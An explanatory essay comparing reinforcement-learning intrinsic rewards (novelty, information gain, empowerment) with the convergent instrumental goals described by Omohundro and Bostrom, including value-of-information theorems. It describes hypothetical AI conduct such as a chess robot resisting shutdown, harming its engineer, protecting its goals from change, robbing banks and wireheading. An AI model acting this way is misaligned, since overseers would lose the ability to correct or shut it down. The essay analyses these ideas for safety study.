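# How intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning correspond to convergent instrumental goals

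## Convergent instrumental goals and intrinsic rewards

A convergent instrumental goal is something that helps an agent reach a wide range of other goals, such as staying in operation, having more money, or knowing more. An intrinsic reward is a bonus that a designer gives a learning program for something other than doing its task, such as encountering a new situation or improving a skill. Writers on the risks of advanced AI developed the idea of convergent goals, starting with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. The idea of intrinsic rewards came from psychology by way of robotics, and the people who developed it mostly wanted machines that would explore and learn without constant instruction.

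Convergent instrumental goals and intrinsic rewards overlap a good deal. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to seek information, improve their own abilities and gain control over resources as means to whatever other goals they had. Reinforcement learning researchers have designed rewards for novelty, improvement and influence over the environment, so their agents pursue much the same things as ends in themselves.

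### Agents, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. The agent learns by changing this rule to increase the *return*, the total reward still to come. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the objective as the expected value of this sum. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return. With γ at 0.99, it adds about 0.90. Every goal on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists is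 a kind of preparation, so an agent with a low discount factor has little reason to pursue them.

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) uses "agent" to mean only the part of a robot or animal that learns from reward. The mechanism that computes the reward, which he calls the critic, is outside the agent but may well be inside the robot. The mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from, so a designer can reward an agent for winning, for seeing something new, or for both. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for combining the two, E + βI, where E is the extrinsic reward for the task, I is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer typically tunes by hand.

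A *terminal goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake (Bostrom's term is "final goal"), and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps with another goal. In reinforcement learning, reward plays the role of a terminal goal, since learning raises the return and serves no further goal. Other things gain instrumental value by leading to reward, and an agent can learn that value. Many agents learn to predict their return and treat a rise in the prediction as a small reward in itself. In Barto's example, a backgammon program reinforces an early move because the move sets up a win much later. Calling reward a terminal goal describes the agent's design, since a trained system may end up pursuing something slightly different from the reward that training pushes it towards.

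### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Nearly all goals require space, time, matter and energy, and having more of these usually allows a better result. A system that reasons well about its goal will therefore come to want more of these resources, whatever the goal is.

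In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) uses a chess robot as a running example to illustrate four groups of drives. The robot's utility function, the numerical score it assigns to outcomes, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

*Self-protection* becomes a subgoal because a robot that is switched off wins no more chess games, so a future in which it is off scores very low. If the robot predicts that the engineer will keep trying to unplug it, stopping the engineer permanently also becomes a subgoal, because nothing in the utility function counts against murder. The same reasoning applies to damage and data loss, and leads the robot to make backups, detect errors and keep copies in distant places. The robot would also protect its utility function. It would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

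Omohundro's discussion of *resource acquisition* starts with a chess robot, which would play better with more computing power and more money for chess books and tutors. He reasons that this could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. He also includes exploration and information under this heading, which matters for any comparison with curiosity rewards. The robot explores to find resources before others do, and it gathers information by trading, spying or using better sensors.

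*Efficiency* means getting more out of what the robot already has. Discovering and installing a faster search algorithm takes resources once but helps in every later game, so the robot benefits more the earlier it does this. Omohundro adds that each part of a system should receive resources until the last unit contributes as much to expected utility there as it would anywhere else.

*Self-improvement* means redesigning the whole system. It requires an accurate model of the current design, an explicitly stated utility function, and the removal of irrationalities. In the talk, Omohundro illustrates irrationality with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and fuel travelling in circles.

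The number of groups has varied. A slide in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), a talk from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, lists six, with goal preservation and reproduction as separate entries. Omohundro also allows exceptions to goal preservation. A very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals, and a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for retribution to make its threats credible.

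The chess robot presumably has a register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is to make that register as large as possible, the robot can simply increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to laboratory rats that pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation and refused food, which is why it is called *wireheading*. He thinks the problem disappears if the utility function refers to games won in the world. However, a reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as a signal, so wireheading remains possible.

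This is a thought experiment about an idealised reasoner. The robot's model of the world has to include the facts that it has a plug, that engineers can pull it and that banks hold money. An ordinary chess program models only the 64 squares of the board, so it cannot represent its own shutdown, let alone prevent it. Omohundro restricts the claim to sufficiently powerful systems that can model the future effects of their actions, and the argument depends heavily on this restriction.

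### Bostrom's thesis and his five categories

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the idea more carefully. He first defends an *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine's only final goal might be to calculate digits of pi. This would seem to make such machines impossible to predict, and he offers instrumental convergence as a partial remedy.

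Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" "for a wide ...". He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

The instrumental convergence thesis combines the claim that certain things are useful for most purposes with the claim that many agents will notice this and act on it. The first claim can be true without the second, since an unintelligent agent could fail to seek information even in a world where information is extremely useful. Bostrom connects the claims through intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has.

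He then describes five categories.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for the goal if it is still around. It need not place any final value on its own survival.
- **Goal-content integrity.** The agent's present goals have a better chance if it still holds them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considers this in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself or switch bodies, and what has to last is the goal.
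- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. Bostrom places information here, with limits on how much of it is worth having.
- **Technological perfection.** This means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, from faster algorithms to better materials.
- **Resource acquisition.** Even modest goals can absorb a great deal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check, and check again, that it really has made 32.

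Bostrom's list covers much the same goals as Omohundro's but groups them differently. Bostrom splits Omohundro's self-protection into survival and the protection of goals. Omohundro's efficiency falls mostly under Bostrom's technological perfection, and his self-improvement mostly under cognitive enhancement. Omohundro counts information as a resource, while Bostrom groups it with intelligence.

Each category has exceptions. An agent may alter its own goals to win the trust of a bargaining partner, or because a rarely used part of them takes too many resources to store. A new technology may not be worth the effort of learning it. Bostrom says that even where the thesis holds, we can use it to predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values, but not which actions it will take to do so.

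He also dislikes the word "drive". He grants that it is short and evocative, but thinks it suggests a felt urge of the kind that willpower sometimes resists. His counterexample is filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims, though nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

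### Intrinsic motivation in psychology

Psychologists had argued over the same word, "drive", half a century earlier. In Clark Hull's theory, dominant in the 1940s, a drive was a push from a bodily deficit such as hunger, thirst or pain, and behaviour that reduced the deficit was rewarding. If an animal seemed to like anything else, it was because that thing had regularly come along with food or relief. The theory therefore treated curiosity as a learned means of reducing such deficits.

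Barto recounts the main findings that counted against the idea that animals learn to explore for the sake of food. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle without being given food or water for it. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food. Finally, a learned reward stops being rewarding unless the thing it predicts keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding even when no food follows.

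Some researchers responded by adding a drive to explore or a drive to manipulate to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were hardly drives, because they serve no bodily need, they fade gradually instead of ending in satisfaction, and an animal may act to increase them. He proposed treating them together as a motive towards competence, by which he meant dealing effectively with one's environment.

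Most later work quotes the definition of intrinsic motivation from Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something "for its inherent satisfactions" and not for a "separable consequence". They are extrinsically motivated when they do it to obtain a separate outcome. Ryan and Deci accept that curious and playful behaviour brings adaptive benefits, but say that the animal does not seem to do it for those benefits.

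They also describe a way to test for the difference. An experimenter has people work on a task, some of them for a reward, then tells them that this part is over and leaves them alone with the task and a few distractions. The time they still spend on the task measures their intrinsic motivation, because the task is no longer a means to payment or approval.

In psychology, the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is close to the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. Reinforcement learning uses the words differently. There, an extrinsic reward is the reward for the task, which expresses what the designer wants done. The agent pursues it for its own sake, just as much as it pursues an intrinsic reward.

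### A definition for machines

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan note that it is hard to say what an activity is "for" in people and harder in robots, and that a test based on instrumental value can become circular. They turned instead to Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who had asked in the 1960s which properties of a stimulus make an animal investigate it. Colour and loudness play some part, but Berlyne gave the leading role to novelty, change, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity, ambiguity and indistinctness. He called these "collative variables" because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. A stimulus is novel or surprising only relative to what the observer has seen before or expects to see.

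Oudeyer and Kaplan derive a definition of intrinsic motivation from this. An activity is intrinsically motivating for a robot or an animal if it attracts them mainly through the "comparison of information from different stimuli", "independently of their semantics", that is, whatever the stimuli happen to mean. A reward that a robot receives whenever any of its sensors gives a reading it failed to predict is intrinsic, because the formula treats a camera pixel and a battery gauge alike, as streams of numbers. A reward for increasing its battery charge falls outside the definition, because someone had to know which stream of numbers was the battery and that a full one is good. Hunger and thirst fall outside for the same reason, and Berlyne himself had classed them as sources of extrinsic motivation.

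Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish intrinsic motives from internal ones. Hunger, for example, is internal but not intrinsic. They also give the example of children doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by his parents has an external, extrinsic motive. If he works because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework serves another goal. Only the child who enjoys the maths problem as he would a video game has an intrinsic motive.

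The term is now used more loosely. Belikov counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment, so a reward based on a battery gauge would count. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term even more broadly, to any reward that the learner assigns to its own experience, including one for putting a language model's answer between the right tags. A sense closer to Oudeyer and Kaplan's is more useful for a comparison with convergent goals. In this sense, an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, learning or influence, and not on success at the task. The main families are rewards for knowledge, competence and control.

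The choice of definition affects what the comparison can prove. Barto doubts that a sharp line separates extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. He sees a continuum, with extrinsic rewards for things that directly affect an animal's evolutionary success, such as eating, and intrinsic rewards for things that affect it through a longer and less certain chain, such as play. Similarly, *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes a signal that can drive an agent to learn a skill that has no immediate use but may be useful later. If eventual usefulness is part of what makes a reward intrinsic, it is unsurprising that intrinsic rewards resemble generally useful means. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition doesn't require usefulness. It even allows a reward for *predictable* situations, which would typically keep a robot from exploring. An overlap between convergent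 goals and rewards that meet their definition is therefore a finding about which rewards people chose to build. Their definition also excludes survival and energy, which partly explains why these are absent among intrinsic rewards.

### Means that become ends

Omohundro's chess robot buys chess books because reading them helps it win games. It stops reading when it would win more games by spending the next hour at the board.

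Suppose a designer instead gives the robot the combined reward of one point for a win plus β for every board position it has never seen before. If β is 0.05, and we ignore discounting, twenty new positions are worth as much as a win. A robot in a winning position may then earn more by prolonging the game to reach new positions, even if nothing it sees there will help it win later, because the size of the novelty bonus depends on β and how many unseen positions remain, not on whether those positions are useful.

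Designers add novelty bonuses because in many tasks reward is rare and comes only after a long run of correct actions. An agent that has never found any reward has had no chance to learn that exploring leads to it. Omohundro's robot foresees that information will be useful, but an agent with a novelty bonus doesn't need to, because its designer already has. Barto gives the same explanation for natural selection, which could build in a liking for exploration because exploring helped in so many of the environments where an animal's ancestors lived.

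If designers working on very different tasks keep choosing to reward information, competence and control, that seems to support Bostrom's claim that these things are useful for almost any purpose, although the designers may all have been influenced by Berlyne and White. Their choices are weaker evidence for his claim that agents will pursue these things because they are useful. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only while it helps achieve another goal, but it pursues a reward whether or not doing so helps. If a robot explores because it is rewarded for exploring, its behavior does not show that it would have worked out the value of exploring for itself.

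## Matching the reward formulas to the goals

We can see from the formula for an intrinsic reward what increases it, and then ask whether that matches a goal Omohundro or Bostrom described. For example, a formula that rewards an agent for reducing its uncertainty resembles the goal of gathering information.

A match between a reward formula and an instrumental goal shows that their content is similar, but it gives little evidence about how an agent will behave. The usual formulas for curiosity contain no term for survival, yet *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) points out that avoiding death in Atari video games helps an agent collect curiosity rewards as well as finish the game. An agent may also have a reward for control and never learn how to earn it. A match also doesn't establish either claim in Bostrom's thesis, that certain things help with most goals and that agents will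 pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that writers often assume or argue that the second claim follows from the first.

A match does show what designers chose to reward, and some of them had general usefulness in mind. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that intrinsic motivation benefits an organism because it is "beneficial for a wide range of scenarios", which is nearly Bostrom's phrase. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, similarly describes intrinsic rewards as rewards for "generally useful" tasks.

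### Four tests of a match

Names like "curiosity" and "competence" can make a match look better than it is, so it helps to ask four more specific questions.

One test of a match is whether the reward tracks the same quantity as the goal. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) shows that three rewards can differ widely in a small grid world with patches of ordinary floor and patches of ice, on which the agent slips at random. Novelty depends only on how often the agent has visited a cell. Information gain is high wherever the agent's model of what will happen next is still uncertain, on floor or ice. Empowerment is high on the floor, where each action has a predictable result, and low on the ice. A familiar patch of floor therefore has high empowerment but offers hardly any novelty or information gain.

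*Does the reward stop when the quantity no longer helps?* Suppose an agent watches a fair coin, and its reward is its surprise at each flip, in bits. Even after it has learned the coin is fair, it gets 1 bit for every flip. Murphy shows that this sort of reward settles at the inherent randomness of the source, so a curious agent may never leave a television that shows static (the *noisy-TV problem*). Now suppose the reward is how much each flip changes the agent's beliefs about the coin's bias. If the agent starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, it gets about 0.28 bits on average for the first flip and less than 0.01 for the hundredth.

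*Does it look far enough ahead?* Convergent goals often bring benefits only after a long time. The simpler of the two agents that Mantiuk and colleagues built computes its empowerment only one step ahead. By that measure, an agent that can move in four directions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment in any open cell, whether or not there is a door ten steps away. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a widely used curiosity reward, has a related problem. It learns which features of a scene matter by predicting which action came between two successive observations. It can therefore miss consequences that appear only several steps later, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) point out in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. Adding up such rewards over a long future does not help if the formula leaves out what matters later.

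Most intrinsic rewards are functions of sensor readings, whereas instrumental goals such as having money or a working body concern things in the world. Oudeyer and Kaplan define empowerment as the most information that a sequence of actions can pass through the environment to the robot's sensors. By this measure, a robot that can call up any of 1,000 pictures on a screen has about 10 bits of empowerment, while a robot that can open any one of four storerooms has 2 bits. The storerooms would probably be more useful for most goals.

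### The matches

In the table below, a match is *close* if the reward and the goal concern the same quantity, even if the match has other faults. It is *partial* if the reward concerns something that usually accompanies the goal but can occur without it. It is *nominal* if the reward and the goal have little in common beyond how they are described.

| Reward family | What earns the reward | Nearest convergent goal | Match |
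|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and prediction error | Reaching unfamiliar states, or failing to predict what comes next | Gathering information | Partial |
| Information gain | Becoming less uncertain about how the world works | Gathering information | Close |
| Learning progress | Getting better at predicting or doing something | Self-improvement | Partial |
| Goal achievement | Reaching self-set goals, or acquiring distinct skills | Self-improvement | Partial |
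| Empowerment | Being where actions have the most influence on later observations | Acquiring resources | Partial |
| Homeostatic and survival rewards | Keeping energy or another variable near a set point, or staying in operation | Self-preservation | Close for survival, partial for energy |
| Model-judged interestingness | Doing what a language model considers interesting | Gathering information or self-improvement | Nominal |

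Novelty usually brings information, since an agent tends to have most to learn in places it has rarely been. But the coin-watching agent shows that surprise can continue after learning has stopped. A reward based on counting visits avoids that problem because it shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. However, it also rewards the agent for entering its thousandth empty corridor, even if the agent could have predicted exactly what was there.

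Information gain fixes both problems, so it gets the better verdict. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a shift in the field from rewarding "what surprises the agent" to rewarding "what the agent is coming to understand". But the formula still rewards learning all facts equally. An agent could get a large reward for learning the position of every pebble on a beach, whereas an agent that wanted information as a means to other goals would care only about facts that could improve a decision (the *value of information*).

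The learning-progress reward is partly a response to the same noisy-TV problem, and it stops when the agent has mastered an activity or is no longer improving at it. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against calculating it by comparing recent prediction errors with earlier ones regardless of the situation. A robot that had been trying to predict a leaf in the wind could then earn a large reward by turning to a white wall, where its errors would drop although it had learned nothing. They instead compare errors only among similar situations. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a design with two levels, in which the higher level tracks how fast the lower one is improving and chooses what to practise. This is fairly close to self-improvement because it concerns the agent's own learning, but Omohundro meant redesigning the whole system, and this agent does not change its learning method.

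An agent that practises reaching its own goals also gains abilities, but a useless ability earns as much reward as a useful one. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme, the meaning of a goal has no effect on how interesting it is, and one of their formulas gives the highest reward for choosing the goals the robot is worst at reaching. Some methods reward an agent for acquiring skills that an observer could tell apart, so ten distinguishable ways of falling over could earn as much as ten ways of walking.

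The case for matching empowerment with resources comes partly from researchers who study empowerment. Aubret and colleagues connect it with the wish for money, social status and strength, reasoning that someone with many resources can do more than someone with few. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) goes further and argues that seeking empowerment often amounts to seeking power, so an agent can seek power as an end as well as a means. However, the match between empowerment and resources is not close.

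An agent that wants resources as a means to its goals will eventually spend them, but empowerment rewards an agent only for having options, not for using them. The formula also counts the outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of whether any of them is worth having. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* instead defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and finds that this definition matches intuition in some situations where empowerment does not.

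A bonus for every step that the agent stays in operation matches self-preservation in rewarding survival, but the agent keeps receiving it even when survival no longer serves any other goal. Rewards for energy are a looser match. Once its battery is full, a robot rewarded for keeping it full has no reason to get a second one, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker can always use more. The robot also has a reason to tamper with the battery gauge. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition excludes these rewards, but they belong in the table because they are the closest thing to self-preservation that designers have built.

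The last row has no quantity to compare. Murphy describes methods that prompt a language model to propose goals that are new and plausibly useful to people. A model that judges well what is interesting might pick out useful knowledge better than any formula does, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

The matches also depend on which list of goals one uses. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives fewer examples than Omohundro or Bostrom, including survival, acquiring tools and resources, and preserving existing goals. The rewards for knowledge and skill don't obviously match any of those three, and the table has no row for preserving existing goals.

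### Disagreements between taxonomies

Researchers have sorted intrinsic rewards in several incompatible ways. In 2008, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed three classes. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how a robot's predictions compare with its observations, competence-based rewards on how its achievements compare with the goals it sets itself, and morphological rewards on relations between sensor readings at a single moment, such as several sensors changing together. They put empowerment in the knowledge-based class with information gain, because both use probabilities of sensor readings and neither needs a self-set goal.

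The 2019 survey by Aubret and colleagues divides intrinsic rewards into two classes, knowledge acquisition and skill learning. It puts empowerment under knowledge acquisition, on the grounds that an agent's knowledge includes what it can and cannot control. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), by the same authors, instead uses three classes: surprise, novelty and skill learning. It classifies rewards based on counting visits, the main example of novelty in the 2019 survey, under surprise.

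Murphy also uses two classes, but puts empowerment in the competence class as a way of choosing goals, along with learning progress and goals proposed by language models. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven earlier surveys and found that most have one broad category for knowledge and another for skills, though the names vary.

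Other work adds a class for the variety of an agent's experience. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that train without a task reward, divides eight methods into knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based classes. Data-based methods reward an agent for spreading its visits widely over possible states, however predictable those states are. One of the eight methods could go in two classes because it has versions with and without skills. A later method, CIC, is also hard to classify. *AMPED* (2025) calls it both data-based and competence-based, while *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) calls it data-based because CIC performed best on the benchmark with only the data-based part of its reward.

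Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, use a similar division into curiosity, entropy and competency, but say it is a way of organising the topic, not a strict partition. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) includes the same caveat. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats empowerment and several other accounts as variations on a single principle, which leaves little reason to draw firm boundaries.

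Much of the disagreement comes from classifying rewards by different criteria. Empowerment uses information theory, which groups it with knowledge, but it rewards influence, which groups it with competence. It is especially hard to separate from skill learning. Kutscher and colleagues explain that skill-discovery methods apply the idea of empowerment to whole policies instead of single actions, and they classify both under competency. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes skill discovery a subcategory of empowerment.

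Treating control as a third family, alongside knowledge and competence, is therefore a choice. The main argument for it is that an agent can have control without learning anything. Rewards for information and progress fall to zero once an agent has a perfect model and has mastered every skill, but its empowerment can stay high. Bostrom divides the convergent goals similarly, listing resources separately from cognitive enhancement.

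If we put empowerment under competence instead, its nearest goal becomes self-improvement and the match drops from partial to nominal. An agent can raise its empowerment by walking from the corner of a room to the middle, without getting better at anything. If we put it under knowledge, the nearest goal becomes gathering information, and the match is again nominal, because an agent that knows the room perfectly still gets more reward in the middle. Either way, the table loses its only row for resources, although the formula and the agent haven't changed.

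Adding a class for data-based rewards would split the first row. Prediction-error rewards would still correspond to gathering information, while rewards for visiting a wider range of states would correspond more closely to the exploration that Omohundro counted under resource acquisition.

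## Theorems on the value of information and rewards for information

Among the rewards for knowledge, information gain most closely matches the instrumental goal of acquiring knowledge, but it rewards an agent for learning useless facts as well as useful ones. We can use decision theory to measure what a piece of information is worth to a particular agent, and so work out how much the reward differs from the goal.

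The *value of information* is the rise in an agent's expected success from seeing the information before deciding. The main theorem is that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, free information never makes a decision worse on average, and it is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. Philosophers usually credit this theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces an earlier version to two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931. In the 1960s the engineer Ronald Howard used the same quantity to calculate how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information.

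### Why free information never hurts

Suppose an observation has several possible results, and result k has probability p(k). Let v(a, k) be the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen k. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action to cover every result, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ p(k) v(a, k) ].

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, and expects

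Σ p(k) [ max over a of v(a, k) ].

Let a\* be the best action without looking. An agent that looks could still choose a\* after every result and do just as well as an agent that doesn't look. Since it chooses the best action for each result instead, it does at least as well. If a\* is the best action whatever the result, the two agents do equally well and the information has no value.

For example, suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open only one. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it can inspect the boxes first, so the inspection is worth 0.5.

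Information can be relevant to a decision and still have no value. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that the prize is in the left box, and someone offers a hint that is correct 75% of the time. Even if the hint points to the right-hand box, the left one still has a 75% chance of holding the prize. The agent will open the left box either way, so it gains nothing from the hint.

Good's theorem holds for any utility function, so it is good evidence for the first half of Bostrom's thesis, that some things are useful for most goals. The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result, that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when we could imitate the second by randomly scrambling the first one's output. However, neither result implies that a particular fact is useful for most goals. For example, the location of the prize is worth nothing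 to an agent whose only goal is to play chess.

### When the theorem fails

Bostrom mentions the theorem in a footnote and adds that its idealisations often fail in the real world. They fail most often because information takes time and effort to acquire and memory to store. If inspecting the boxes reduces the agent's payoff by 0.6, the agent should just guess. An agent with a reliable adviser may also have little need for knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

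The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could find out who the villain is before she chooses, but that would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography, which she would enjoy less than the unspoiled novel.

Other agents can also make information harmful. Suppose the owner of the two boxes watches the agent and removes the prize if it looks inside. Looking then lowers the agent's chance of getting the prize from 0.5 to 0, even though looking carries no direct penalty. In an example from Schwarz, a reliable predictor has already filled a black box and a white box. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to see whether it was raining, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one.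 Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks each prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average before it looked. It therefore should not look, at least if it judges actions by what they cause.

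Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes that observing something does not change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Another assumption is that the agent expects to reason properly after the observation. A prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of any experimental result has good reason not to run the experiment.

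Finally, the theorem depends on a particular theory of rational choice. Skyrms explains that it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can only put the chance of rain between 20% and 60%.

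Most of these exceptions are unusual enough that information is still useful in a wide range of situations, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires. The exception that matters most for reinforcement learning is that every step an agent spends gathering information delays its reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step inspection of the boxes is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 instead of 0.5.

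### The formulas for knowledge-based rewards

Oudeyer and Kaplan give formulas for the main rewards for knowledge. In each one, C is a constant that the designer chooses.

- Novelty: C × (1 − P(e)), where P(e) is the probability that the robot gave to the event e before it happened.
- Prediction error: C × the distance between what the robot predicted and what it observed.
- Information gain: C × (H before − H after), where H is the robot's uncertainty. If it is considering several possibilities with probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits.

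To calculate the value of information, we need a list of the actions the agent could take and the utility of each, but none of these three formulas includes either.

The novelty formula gives almost the full reward for any sufficiently rare event, whether or not the robot learns anything from it. Designers often use visit counts instead and give a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. This bonus can still mislead an agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a television with infinitely many different, useless channels.

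Prediction error has the noisy-TV problem, since the robot can never learn to predict random events.

Information gain solves that problem if H measures the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. However, the number of bits is a poor guide to their value, even when every bit concerns the prize. With even odds, inspecting the boxes provides 1 bit and is worth 0.5. A hint that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19 bits but is worth 0.25. For the agent that was already 90% sure, the same hint provides 0.07 bits and is worth nothing.

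The formula can also penalise an agent for learning. If new evidence takes the agent from 90% sure to 50% sure, its uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, so its reward is negative, although it may have just avoided a mistake. The average reward over everything the agent might see is never negative.

### Irrelevant facts and pure noise

Now suppose the agent has time for only one activity before it opens a box. It can inspect the boxes, read facts unrelated to the prize, or watch ten flips of a coin it already knows is fair.

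| Activity | Surprise | Information gain | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the boxes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Reading irrelevant facts | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.5 |
| Watching ten coin flips | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |

Without a bonus, the agent inspects the boxes. If its designer adds a bonus of b for each bit of information it gains before choosing a box, inspecting is worth 1 + b and reading is worth 0.5 + 10b, so the agent prefers to read once b is greater than about 0.056. With b at 0.1, for example, it gets 1.5 for reading and only 1.1 for inspecting. After reading, the agent still has to guess where the prize is, and it finds the prize half the time.

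To be safe, the bonus per bit must be less than about a ninth of what the inspection adds to the expected prize. The threshold would be lower if the agent also received the bonus for what it learns by opening a box. An agent that read the facts would then gain another bit from finding out where the prize was, so it would prefer reading once b exceeded 0.05.

Only an agent rewarded for surprise will choose the coin flips. But the facts are real information, so even an agent that measures information gain perfectly will choose them. The facts eventually run out, though an agent could watch coin flips forever.

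### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues give a more general account of when such bonuses help. They consider an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, but knows how likely each one is. They define its situation as its physical state together with its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so learning something changes the agent's situation, just as walking through a door does. This setup is called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

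Their example is a caterpillar that has just hatched on a weed. The weed is usually the best food in the area, but 10% of the time there is something better on a nearby bush. Checking the bush takes energy. An ideal caterpillar takes its future learning into account, since it knows it can stay if the bush is good and return if the bush is empty. If it gives enough weight to later rewards, it checks the bush.

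As Lidayan and colleagues model them, many common learning algorithms instead choose the policy that looks best given their current beliefs, and ignore that they will revise that policy. A caterpillar that chose this way would evaluate the trip as if it had to stay at the bush even after finding nothing there. An agent faced with the two boxes would evaluate inspection as if it were going to open the same box whatever it saw, so it would expect only 0.5, the same as from guessing. A bonus for information can compensate for this error.

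They then split the value of a situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what an ideal agent could expect from its current physical state if it knew only what it knew at the start. The value of information is whatever its history adds to that. If V(s, h) is the value of being in state s with history h, and h₀ is the starting history, then

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

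where the part in brackets is the value of information. After inspecting the boxes, the agent has 0.5 of each. After reading the facts, it has an opportunity worth 0.5 and information worth nothing.

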